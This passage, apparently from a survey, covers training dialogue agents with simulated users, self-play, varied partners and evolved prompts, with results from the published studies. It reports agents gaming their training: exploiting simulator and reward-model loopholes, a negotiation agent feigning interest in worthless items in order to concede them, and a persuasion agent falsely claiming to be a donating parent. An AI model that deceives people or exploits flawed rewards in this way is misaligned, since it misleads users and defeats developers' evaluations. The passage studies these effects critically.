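3. The system checks that the bar should serve beer. A "yes" goes on top, and the simulator takes three moves at once: yes, cheap and central.
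4. The system recommends Murphy's on Main Square. This supplies the name and address, so the program deletes those two questions. The simulator asks for the phone number.
5. The system gives the number. Only the goodbye is left, and the simulator uses it to end the conversation.

The simulator makes a random, usually small number of moves at a time, so a system that asked for four details at once would usually get only some of them in the next reply. Designers can also set all the probabilities by hand, which helps when they have no recordings.

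The researchers trained a tourist information system on 60,000 of these simulated conversations. Because speech recognition is unreliable, the system kept a probability for each possible state of the dialogue. Forty people then held 160 conversations with it. The speech recogniser got almost 30% of the words wrong, but the system still recommended a correct venue in 145 conversations, or 90.6%. This was good evidence that a hand-built simulator could train a usable system. The researchers noted that it did not show that the strategy was the best available, and they did not compare it with strategies from other simulators.

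Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, built a public simulator of users booking cinema tickets. It draws its goals from 280 annotated conversations and can garble what the agent receives by dropping a detail or changing its value. A conversation succeeds if the agent answers all the user's questions and books the right tickets within the allowed number of turns. If no film meets the user's wishes, the conversation counts as a failure even when the agent correctly explains this, though Li and colleagues thought this made little difference when comparing algorithms.

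The simulator's rules took a lot of work to write, and a simulator learned from data would have been easier to move to a new task. But Li and colleagues warned that agents can easily learn to exploit the errors and loopholes of a learned simulator, so that a failed conversation counts as a success. This problem returned when researchers began using language models to simulate users.

### Judging simulators by the agents they train

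*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian et al., 2019) compared six simulators for restaurant search. Three chose their moves from an agenda, and three had learned from recorded conversations how to choose them. Each worded its moves with hand-written templates, sentences retrieved from the recordings, or a neural network. One of the learned simulators was a single end-to-end network.

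Shi and colleagues trained an agent on each simulator and tested it on all six. They also had 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, try each agent and report whether it had solved their problem. A partly solved problem counts as half in the last column.

| Simulator that trained the agent | Success with that simulator | Mean success with the other five | Problems solved for people |
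|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 98.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 98.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, end to end | 79.8% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

The agent with the highest success on its own simulator ranked fourth with people. The agent that did best with people had the second-lowest success on its own simulator, probably because retrieved sentences are more varied than templates and so harder to understand. The agent trained on templates alone succeeded in only 54% of conversations when the agenda-based simulator used retrieved sentences instead.

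Across all six agents, the correlation with people's reports is 0.77 for success on the training simulator and 0.84 for success on the other five simulators. The agent trained end to end, which did worst everywhere, accounts for much of the first figure. Without it, the correlations are −0.54 and 0.82. Five or six agents are too few for precise estimates, but testing on the other simulators ranked the five better agents far more accurately than testing on the training simulator. It did not predict how often the agents would succeed with people. The agent trained on learned moves and retrieved sentences succeeded in only half of its conversations with the other simulators, but solved 82% of people's problems.

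Shi and colleagues attribute the learned simulators' weakness to the way they follow the most common paths in the recordings. Real users often asked whether anything else was available. The agenda rules explicitly included this question, but the learned simulators seldom asked it, so agents trained on them had little practice answering it.

Realistic conversations did not guarantee good training. Ten volunteers who read simulated conversations gave the simulator with learned moves and templates the highest overall rating, 4.74, and the agenda-based simulator with generated sentences 3.36. When people used the resulting agents, the one trained with the higher-rated simulator solved 78% of their problems and the other solved 90%. Fluent, coherent conversations impress readers, but an agent also needs practice with less common situations.

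By 2020, Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, treated simulator bias as a known risk because it could produce agents that do poorly with people. They described methods that alternated between real users and a learned model of them, and others that trained the agent and the simulated user together. Shi and colleagues had cautioned that training both can be unstable and may lead the pair to exploit the task.

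### Negotiators trained on a copy of themselves

Once a neural network could produce whole sentences, developers could have it talk to a copy of itself instead of writing a simulator. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) did this with negotiation in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which together are worth 10 points to each player. Each player knows only what the items are worth to itself, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

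In "Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" (2017), researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had two copies negotiate and improved one by reinforcement learning, using the points it scored as the reward. They kept the other copy fixed because the language drifted away from English when both learned. They also made one update on the human data after every four reinforcement updates.

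They also tested a planning method called rollouts. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates, simulates five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each, and sends the one with the best expected score. The table shows results with the fixed imitator and with people, who had been told their partner was human.

| Agent | Points with the imitator | Points with people | Deals reached with people |
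|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the imitator but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues report that it beat imitation with people too, but this holds only for negotiations that ended in a deal, where the average rose from 6.2 to 6.4. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, because it averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1 when they reached a deal. But so many of its negotiations ended with nothing for either side that it still scored slightly lower with people than the plain imitator did. Only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning scored higher than the imitator with people overall.

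The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the imitator than on people, who often preferred scoring no points to giving in to a stubborn partner. The agents also began some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. In the human data, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the model associated them with the other side accepting.

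Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which an agent showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as a "compromise". In one negotiation, four books and a ball were worthless to the agent, while two hats were worth five points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When its partner refused, it offered to take only the hats and ended with all 10 points. The researchers call this learning to deceive, although nobody had rewarded the agent for deception and the people in the data were generally honest. A partner who accepts such a deal is misled, but the example does not show that the agent represented what its partner believed, because a habit of asking for too much and then backing down would produce the same conversation.

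*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) tested self-play with language models on a modified version of the game, in which a player's reward could also depend on the partner's score. The conversations became less varied, and self-play did not seem to teach the models high-level negotiation tactics.

### Language drift

Lewis and colleagues kept one partner fixed so that the agents would keep speaking English, but the other agent can learn a fixed partner's weaknesses. If both partners learn, they can change the language, because the reward depends on whether the partner responds usefully, and a private code can achieve this as well as English can.

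This change is called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms found in earlier experiments. Agents can lose grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change meaning, as when "an old teaching" comes to mean an old man. An agent's actions can also stop matching its words, as when it agrees to one trade and then carries out another. Agents whose language has drifted work poorly with people.

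One remedy keeps showing the agents human text while they practise. With $L_{\text{task}}$ for the error on the task and $L_{\text{human}}$ for the error in predicting human sentences, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{human}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the human text. The supervised updates in *Deal or No Deal?* work on the same principle.

Seeded iterated learning changes how the agent passes on what it has learned. It starts with a "student" that already speaks the language and repeats three steps:

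1. Copy the student to make a "teacher", and train the teacher briefly on the task with a partner.
2. Have the teacher produce messages for many examples of the task.
3. Train the student to imitate those messages, but stop before it can memorise them.

The idea comes from research on how human languages keep their structure from one generation to the next. A learner who hears only a limited sample picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated exceptions. Lu and colleagues therefore expected the student to learn the teacher's progress on the task without most of its drift. In population-based training, by contrast, a learner copies another's weights and so inherits all its quirks.

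The first test of seeded iterated learning was a small game in which one network describes an object in five words and another reconstructs it. Before the two networks practised together, the task score and the share of correct words were both about 65%. Seeded iterated learning raised both scores more than practice alone or practice mixed with the original examples.

The larger test was a translation game in which one network translates French into English, another translates that English into German, and the pair is scored only on the German. Plain joint training improved the German but severely degraded the English. Seeded iterated learning also improved the German, and it kept the English much closer to human translations.

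*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a second paper by Lu and colleagues, found weaknesses in both remedies. Mixing in human text worked until about 150,000 training steps, when the model's English suddenly collapsed. At the same point, the task and the human text began to pull the model's weights in opposite directions, though this does not prove the conflict caused the collapse. Making the human text count for more in training only delayed the collapse and lowered the task score. With seeded iterated learning, the English did not collapse, but the model gave human translations a low probability, so its English may have differed from the way people write.

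Adding human text to the teacher's training combined the strengths of both remedies. The English came closest to the reference translations and did not collapse, while the German was about as good as with either remedy alone. The combined method predicted human sentences worse than mixing in human text alone did. All these measures compare the agents' output with written text, so they don't measure how well people would get on with the agents.

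Lu and colleagues also mention the remedy of training agents in a larger group, where a private code shared with one partner is of little use with the others.

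## Training one agent against many partners, 2021–2024

An agent that must succeed with many different partners cannot rely on the habits of one, so it has to find behaviour that works with most of them. Researchers tested this idea by training a single agent against a population of partners, first in a cooking game and then in conversations. How well this works depends on how the partners differ, and adding more partners with the same weakness helps little.

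### Fictitious co-play in Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. To deliver a soup, they put three tomatoes in a pot, wait, fill a dish and carry it to the counter. Both cooks get the same reward, whoever does the work. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified version as a test of cooperation with people. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but far worse with a network that imitated recorded human games and stood in for a human player.

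Many good strategies are arbitrary conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions. An agent that has only played with copies of itself has had no practice in giving way.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, addressed this with a method called fictitious co-play:

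1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. They differ only in their random starting weights, which can lead them to different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished player. The earlier versions play like less skilled partners and cost no extra training.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game.

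Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. When 32 agents learn together instead, they tend to converge on the same way of playing.

Strouse and colleagues changed the partner population to see which kind of variety mattered. The table shows the average number of soups a pair delivered per game.

| Partners during training | With a human stand-in | With varied self-trained agents | With untrained agents |
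|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of each agent | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three versions, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished players only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished players only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

When the new agent trained without its partners' earlier versions, deliveries with the human stand-in fell by more than half. The number of partner agents mattered less. After training with only four self-trained agents, each in three versions of differing skill, the new agent delivered 8.4 soups with the stand-in, more than after training with 32 experts. Performance levelled off at around 32 partner agents.

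The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the other agents, which had trained with themselves, in a group that learned together, or with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred it as a partner, though its lead over the last of these was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

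This is good evidence that varied partners can prepare an agent for people it has never met. It does not show that human data is unnecessary, because the imitation of human players was built from very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and set half of the data aside to build the stand-in used for testing.

The partners also all had the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Self-trained partners all learn to make onion soup because it earns the most. The fictitious co-play agent therefore never trains with a partner that prefers tomatoes, and it spoils the soup of a person who does. Training more partners from different random weights would not help, because the reward steers every partner away from tomatoes.

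Later methods varied the partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for partners that play well with themselves but badly with the partners already found, which pushes each new one towards a different convention. In its user study, only this method's agent scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate new partners and adjusts it with a limited amount of human data.

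### Several simulators for one restaurant agent

Strouse and colleagues warned that complex games might need unrealistically large partner populations, and conversation allows many more kinds of behaviour than a game set in a small kitchen. Developers of dialogue systems had fewer partners, because each simulator took effort to build. In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), Tang, Kulkarni and Yang discuss training an agent with a diverse set of learned user models. In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (2023), Liu, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless present their method as the first to improve a dialogue system with several simulators at once.

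Liu and colleagues added a simulator based on GPT, an early language model, to the six restaurant simulators that Shi and colleagues had built. They trained an agent on four of the seven and kept the other three for cross-simulator tests.

Training on one simulator after another worked badly because the agent forgot what it had learned. After training with two agenda-based simulators, it succeeded in 93% of conversations with the second. Further training on a learned simulator reduced this to 59.5%, and training on the GPT simulator reduced it to 47.5%.

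Mixing the simulators throughout training avoided this. The simplest version picks each one equally often. An adaptive version gives more practice with simulators that the agent finds difficult, much as the AlphaStar league matched its main agents more often with opponents that beat them. At regular intervals, it measures the success rate $x_j$ with each simulator $j$ over 200 conversations. The probability of choosing that simulator is then proportional to

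$$\frac{1}{x_j + b_j - 0.75\,x_{\min}}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the lowest success rate and $b_j$ is a bonus that shrinks the more often the simulator has been used. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of conversations with three simulators and 60% with the fourth. Ignoring the bonus, the fourth now gets half of all conversations and the others a sixth each.

The bonus comes from a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, where it favours neglected options. In this formula it is in the denominator, so it makes a neglected simulator less likely to be chosen, though the effect is small with thousands of conversations per simulator.

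The table compares the results with those of the best agent trained on a single simulator. That simulator used an agenda and sentences retrieved from recordings. The merged version used one new simulator trained on a mixture of dialogues.

| Training | Mean success with all seven simulators | Mean success with the three test simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single simulator | 91.7% | 92.3% | 84% |
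| Merged dialogues | 90.0% | 91.3% | 90% |
| Four simulators, equal shares | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Four simulators, adaptive shares | 92.9% | 94.7% | 92% |

These gains are modest. Five volunteers held 50 conversations with each agent, so the lead of 92% over 84% is a difference of four conversations and could easily be chance. The adaptive version learned faster than the version that trained equally with each simulator, but did no better with people. The test simulators were not fully independent, since the GPT simulator had learned partly from conversations that one of them produced.

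The choice of simulators mattered more than their number. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues left the agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences out of training and used the other three. The agent succeeded with the omitted simulator only about 55% of the time, compared with 89.5% when training had included it. An agent trained on the template simulator alone reached 54%, so adding the other two raised success by only about one percentage point. Averaged over all seven simulators, the agent trained on three scored 85.4%, while the agent trained only on the omitted simulator scored 91.7%.

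### TRIP: bargaining and persuasion with forty personas

In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied conversations in which the two sides want different things, unlike a restaurant search, where the user wants the agent to succeed. In one task, the agent tries to buy a second-hand item cheaply from a simulated seller. In the other, it tries to persuade a simulated user to donate to the charity Save the Children.

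Their method, TRIP, creates its partners from 20 categories of persona, which combine five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, with four decision-making styles. GPT-4 wrote the persona descriptions, and GPT-3.5 played the users. Each simulated user also had a list of ways to resist, such as doubting the charity, stalling or pleading hardship. Zhang and colleagues built 40 simulators for training, spread evenly over the categories, and 300 for testing.

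At each turn, TRIP works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and infers what the user wants, such as a target price, and what the user is likely to do next.
2. A smaller network, the planner, takes the conversation and these inferences and picks a strategy from a fixed list. It has 11 options for bargaining and 10 for persuasion, including naming a new price and telling a personal story.
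3. A language model receives the instruction that goes with the strategy and writes the reply.

Training changes only the planner, which first learns to imitate strategy choices in human conversations, then trains in 1,000 conversations with simulators drawn from the set of 40.

A successful persuasion earns 1, while failure in either task costs 1 and every turn costs 0.1. If a user agrees to donate after three unsuccessful turns, the total is 0.7. In bargaining, the reward for a deal depends on the price:

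$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{P_{\text{deal}} - P_{\text{seller}}}{P_{\text{buyer}} - P_{\text{seller}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{seller}}$ and $P_{\text{buyer}}$ are the seller's and buyer's target prices. For a bicycle with targets of $285 and $142, a deal at $213.50 earns a reward of 0.5. Paying the seller's full target price earns 0, while failing to reach a deal earns −1, so the reward strongly favours reaching some deal.

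After a conversation, the program makes strategies that led to high reward more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In this update, $\theta$ denotes the planner's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $R_t$ is the total reward from turn $t$ onwards, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the planner gave to the strategy it chose. Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before $\alpha$, which would make successful strategies less likely. Maximising reward requires a plus, and the agent's improvement suggests that the minus is a misprint.

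Zhang and colleagues removed parts of TRIP to see what each contributed. They also tested PPDPP, an earlier method that trains a planner on one simulator and does not analyse the user.

| Version | Deals reached | Mean buyer's share | Users persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRIP | 69% | 0.41 | 55% |
| No analysis of the user | 70% | 0.39 | 51% |
| Ten training personas | 67% | 0.35 | 47% |
| One training simulator without a persona | 58% | 0.35 | 44% |
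| PPDPP | 59% | 0.31 | 32% |

Removing the partner population cut success from 0.69 to 0.58 in bargaining and from 0.55 to 0.44 in persuasion. Analyzing the user mattered less, at least once the agent had varied partners.

The buyer's share counts as zero when there is no deal, so dividing its average by the success rate gives the average for completed deals. This is about 0.59 for full TRIP and 0.61 for the version with one training simulator. The partner population therefore seems to have helped the agent reach deals with more kinds of sellers, but not get better prices from those who agreed.

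The versions trained on many personas learned more slowly than PPDPP for the first 400 conversations but overtook it after about 500. In bargaining, further practice with its single partner began to lower PPDPP's success with the test simulators after about 600 conversations. A developer who watched only the training score could miss this decline, because the training partner stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers talk to TRIP, PPDPP and an unmodified language model, with 50 conversations per agent. TRIP did clearly better than both. The result supports the method as a whole, but it does not isolate the benefit of varied partners, because TRIP also analyses the user and the human evaluation did not include the reduced versions of TRIP.

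A more serious limitation of the automatic tests is that GPT-3.5 played the users in both training and testing, and the test personas came from the same 20 categories as the training personas. The tests therefore measured how well the agent handled new descriptions of familiar types. The version trained on one simulator was at a disadvantage because it had no practice with personas. Zhang and colleagues checked the simulators by asking annotators to compare them with real users. In longer conversations, the annotators found the simulator more natural in 34% of comparisons and the human in 15%, with the rest tied. However, a simulator that sounds more natural than a person may still respond to an agent differently than people would.

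In one sample conversation, a simulated user mentions having children to support, and the planner chooses a personal story. The language model then claims to be a parent who has donated $100. The reward does not depend on whether the story is true.

### The gain from averaging over simulators

In the shop example, each variant's score was its true quality plus a simulator-specific advantage. With a variance of 1 for quality and 4 for the advantage, keeping the top quarter raised true quality by only 0.57. Suppose the developers instead score each variant by its average over four simulators. Its true quality is the same with all four. If the advantages are independent, their average has a variance of 4/4 = 1, and keeping the top quarter raises true quality by 0.90.

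Simulators may share quirks, however. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a variant's advantages with any two simulators. It is high if a variant that profits from one simulator's quirks usually profits from the other's. With $n$ simulators, the variance of the average advantage is

$$V_{\text{average}} = V_E\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For four simulators and a correlation of 0.5 this is 2.5, and the gain is about 0.68. The table extends the calculation.

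| Number of simulators | Gain, independent quirks | Gain, correlation 0.5 | Gain, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of simulators is worth no more than two independent ones. At 0.9, going from four simulators to 40 makes almost no difference.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning with randomly chosen partners, since the agent then maximises its average reward over them. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for training on an average of several imperfect rewards. Adding more rewards brings the result closer to training on the true reward if their errors are unbiased, but the agent can still exploit any errors the rewards share.

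In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers, in groups of five. Groups whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than groups that shared one, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. Neither kind of group fully prevented the language model from exploiting errors in the scoring. In one example, all the reward models gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

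### Personas played by one language model

Forty personas on one language model have even more in common than those reward models, because they share all their weights. Their briefs differ, but the model may tend to accept a particular phrase, or to volunteer information when asked, in every role. Nobody knows how strongly such tendencies were correlated across TRIP's simulators. If the correlation was high, the 40 personas offered little more protection against GPT-3.5's quirks than one would have.

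Personas can still improve the agent's true quality through practice, which the averaging example leaves out. A stubborn seller puts the agent in a situation that an easy-going one never creates. But written personas do not always produce different behaviour. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that models can slip back into generic, socially acceptable responses despite distinct personas, while stronger instructions can turn the characters into caricatures.

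*PERSONAWEAVER* (2026) found this kind of clustering in characters generated by three language models. Most characters made with two earlier methods agreed with moral norms and complied with requests, and a general instruction to be diverse did not fix this. Assigning specific reactions, such as evading or refusing a question, produced more variety. TRIP's list of ways to resist does something similar, so its personas probably varied more than they would have with personality descriptions alone.

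A later test also suggests that personas add little on their own. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) scored trained agents with a simulator not used in their training. Adding personas to the role-playing model that an agent trained with raised its score only from 74.7 to 76.8, while training with a simulator fitted to human conversations gave 82.8. *Persona Generators* evolves the program that writes personas so that they cover more human variety, but if a single model plays them all, they could still share its quirks.

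Using different underlying models is a more direct remedy. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that agents became more robust when a simulator's wording was more random, and it proposes using different models as a next step. *MIMESIS* (2026) used nine user models for testing that were not used in training.

For the online shop, using a few unrelated models as customers would therefore probably help more than writing another 200 briefs for the same model. Agents might still demand five facts in their first message, since all three simulators that Schatzmann and colleagues tested rewarded such openings.

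## Evolving the prompts and weights of language-model agents, from 2023

TRIP and the restaurant experiments each improved a single agent. From 2023, researchers also began to evolve whole populations of language-model agents.

### A language model as the mutation operator

Random changes usually turn an instruction into nonsense, just as they break most Core War programs. A language model can write variants that still work. If asked to vary the online shop's instruction "Ask for the order number first", it might write "Ask for the order number, or look the order up by e-mail address."

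According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the first evolutionary methods to use language models for mutation evolved computer programs. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt applied the idea to prompts in 2023. Both score a set of prompts on example tasks, keep the better ones and have a language model write new versions. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to rewrite a prompt.

Later systems differ in how much information they give the mutating model. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the model receives a single prompt and an instruction to rewrite it "with variation", but no results. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), it receives successful debating prompts and a request for a more persuasive one. In *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it receives a failed conversation and criticism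 of what went wrong. The more information the model receives, the more of any improvement may come from how the model rewrites prompts rather than from selection, so improvement over several rounds does not by itself show that selection was responsible.

Rewrites can also fail. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) evolves programming agents that modify themselves, and some attempts at self-improvement produced no change to the code. In its runs on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, each generation had two children. The program tested each child on 60 tasks, but stopped early if the child solved none of the first ten.

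The support system in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* combines mutation with crossover, in which a new prompt has two parents:

1. A language model writes a first set of prompts from the company's business rules.
2. A program runs each prompt on example cases and scores the results.
3. It keeps the best prompts.
4. To fill each free place, a language model blends two of the survivors and then mutates the result.

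Prompts that break a business rule get a fitness of zero or are excluded from selection. Previously, manually improving the prompt for one line of business could take weeks.

The developers tested the search on a routing task, in which the agent decides whether to look in the help articles or pass the user to a human consultant. The table shows the mean accuracy of the prompts in each generation.

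| Generation | Crossover and mutation | Crossover only | Mutation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| First | 66.7% | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| Second | 68.0% | 64.0% | 63.3% |

Mean accuracy rose from 62.6% to 68.0% in two generations. The test had only 30 cases, and the best prompt improved from 20 correct answers to 22. The developers describe no separate test set, so some of the gain may be specific to those cases. The task also involves one decision, not a conversation with a partner who responds.

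LinkedIn then compared the complete new system with the old one for two weeks, randomly assigning real users to each. The new system resolved 42.7% of product and technical questions without a human, compared with 33.7% for the old one, and completed 66.6% of cancellations without one, compared with 61.9%. This is strong evidence that the new system handled more conversations by itself. It doesn't show much about the effect of the evolved prompts, because LinkedIn also changed how the agent searched for information and how the developers evaluated and updated it.

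Prompt evolution in such a system depends on the judge model that supplies the fitness score. LinkedIn's judge agreed with human labels 87% of the time when it scored several aspects of a reply separately, such as whether the help articles supported it. It agreed 67% of the time when it gave only one overall score. Selecting prompts by the single score would therefore have favoured more replies that people considered bad.

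### An evolving bank of dialogue strategies

DarwinTOD applies evolution to agents that book hotels, trains and restaurants. It stores short written strategies in a bank, and several language-model modules draw on them during a conversation. One module works out what the user wants, another decides what to do next, and a third words the reply. The system works as follows:

1. For each new domain, such as hotels, a language model writes ten strategies per module, knowing only the domain's name and the module's job.
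2. At each turn, every module picks a strategy from the bank and criticises the output it receives from the previous module. A simulated user criticises the final reply.
3. After the conversation, the program records whether the task succeeded and stores the full exchange with all the criticism.
4. A language model rewrites strategies that took part in a failed conversation or drew criticism. It sees what went wrong.
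5. The program merges strategies that are nearly the same and deletes those with the lowest fitness, keeping at most ten per domain.

A strategy's fitness is

$$\phi = \frac{H^+ - H^-}{N + 0.01} + 0.3\,g$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ count positive and negative feedback, $N$ is the number of times the modules have used the strategy, and $g$ runs from 0 for the oldest generation to 1 for the newest. The chance of choosing a strategy is proportional to $e^{\phi}$. Suppose an old strategy has 14 positive and 4 negative judgements from 20 uses. Its fitness is about 0.5. A strategy from the newest generation with the same record has a fitness of 0.8, and if these were the only two, the program would choose the newer one 57% of the time. Poor strategies therefore keep getting chances until the program deletes them.

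DarwinTOD rewrites the strategies that have failed and keeps successful ones in the bank, where they are used more often. In the online shop, by contrast, good variants leave more copies. In the published procedure, a rewrite replaces its parent and inherits the parent's feedback record, so its initial fitness reflects the parent's performance. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the failed conversation to check that a rewrite was better before accepting it. This improved the results slightly but made the system take about eleven times as long.

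In the main experiments, the simulated user only criticises. The user's messages come from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 recorded conversations between people, so the system's replies do not affect them. The system therefore cannot learn to steer the simulated user towards convenient replies, but it also gets no practice dealing with the consequences of its own replies. It could still learn to please the simulated user as a critic.

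The main score averages the percentage of conversations in which the system offered a suitable venue and the percentage in which it met all the user's requests, then adds a measure of how closely its wording matches the recordings. The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version, using the language model Qwen3-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 117.3 |
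| Random choice of strategies | 111.8 |
| No merging of similar strategies | 110.9 |
| No deletion of weak strategies | 109.5 |
| No criticism between modules | 99.0 |
| No evolution | 92.3 |

Criticism mattered more than choosing strategies by fitness or deleting weak ones, which suggests that much of the improvement came from informed rewriting. The 25-point gap between the full system and the version without evolution overstates what evolution added, because the full system also began with ten strategies for each domain, while the other version had only one general, handwritten strategy per module. When both used Llama3-8B, the full system scored slightly higher than AgentTOD, the best earlier system (114.9 against 113.0).

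In a separate study of 500 conversations, the simulated user wrote its own replies after the opening message. Zhang and colleagues also had ten experienced evaluators hold 30 conversations each while the system continued to evolve.

| Partner | Success, first half | Success, second half | Turns, first half | Turns, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 87.6% | 92.0% | 12.1 | 9.9 |
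| People | 89.1% | 92.6% | 11.9 | 9.4 |

The system improved by similar amounts with both. But the higher success rate with people was a difference of about five successes in 150 conversations, which could easily be chance. The drop in turns is harder to explain by chance, though the evaluators may have become quicker at using the system. Neither study included a second system that did not evolve, which would have shown how much of the change was due to practice.

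### Choosing among fixed strategies

A partner may change within a single conversation, which is too soon for evolution to adapt, since it usually takes many conversations. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *ALSO* that most prompt-optimisation methods rank prompts on a fixed set of tasks and assume that a prompt's score stays the same. In a negotiation, a firm offer may work at the start but cause a deadlock ten turns later. Their agent therefore chooses its strategy again at every turn.

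It has a list of 12 written strategies. A small network reads the conversation so far and predicts a reward $\hat v_k$ for each strategy $k$. The program keeps a running score that gives older predictions less weight, and uses it to set the probability $p_k$ of choosing each strategy:

$$S_k \leftarrow 0.9\,S_k + \hat v_k, \qquad p_k \propto e^{\eta S_k}$$

Here $\eta$ controls how strongly the program favours the leading strategies. The program adds the chosen strategy to the agent's persona, and the language model writes the next message. A judge model then scores the turn, and the network learns from that score while the language model's weights stay fixed.

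Such a procedure is a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. It has variation, since there are 12 strategies, and it uses the successful ones more. But it has no heredity, because no strategy is a modified copy of another. Since the list of strategies doesn't change, the algorithm can only learn when to use each one, whereas evolution can discover an instruction that nobody wrote.

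Li and colleagues tested the method on Sotopia, a set of 90 social situations in which two language-model agents have private goals. Both agents adapted their strategies during a conversation. GPT-4o, another language model, gave the final scores.

| Method | Overall, all situations | Overall, 14 hard situations | Relationship, hard situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 3.62 | 3.02 | 1.32 |
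| EvoPrompt | 3.74 | 3.29 | 1.93 |
| INSTINCT, another method that predicts scores | 3.85 | 3.43 | 2.16 |
| ALSO | 3.89 | 3.53 | 2.43 |

EvoPrompt had little chance to evolve in this comparison because it updated its five prompts every five turns, and a conversation lasted at most 20 turns. The comparison therefore supports the bandit for quick adaptation, but does not show that the bandit would beat evolution over thousands of conversations.

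The largest gain was in how well the two agents got on, but one example makes the value of that gain less clear. Sophia's goal is to tell a houseguest that she is no longer welcome. With personas alone, the pair argue until time runs out and receive no reward. With ALSO, Sophia acknowledges the guest's position and agrees to a couple more weeks, and the conversation receives a reward of about 0.89. A judge that scores agreement this highly may favour agents that give way.

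### Mutating weights

Written strategies can change only how a model uses the abilities it already has. Evolving weights can change the abilities themselves, especially if the agents also train between rounds of selection. Castanyer and colleagues both evolve and train their populations of adapters. Their teachers and students work on reasoning tasks, not conversation, and a program checks the answers.

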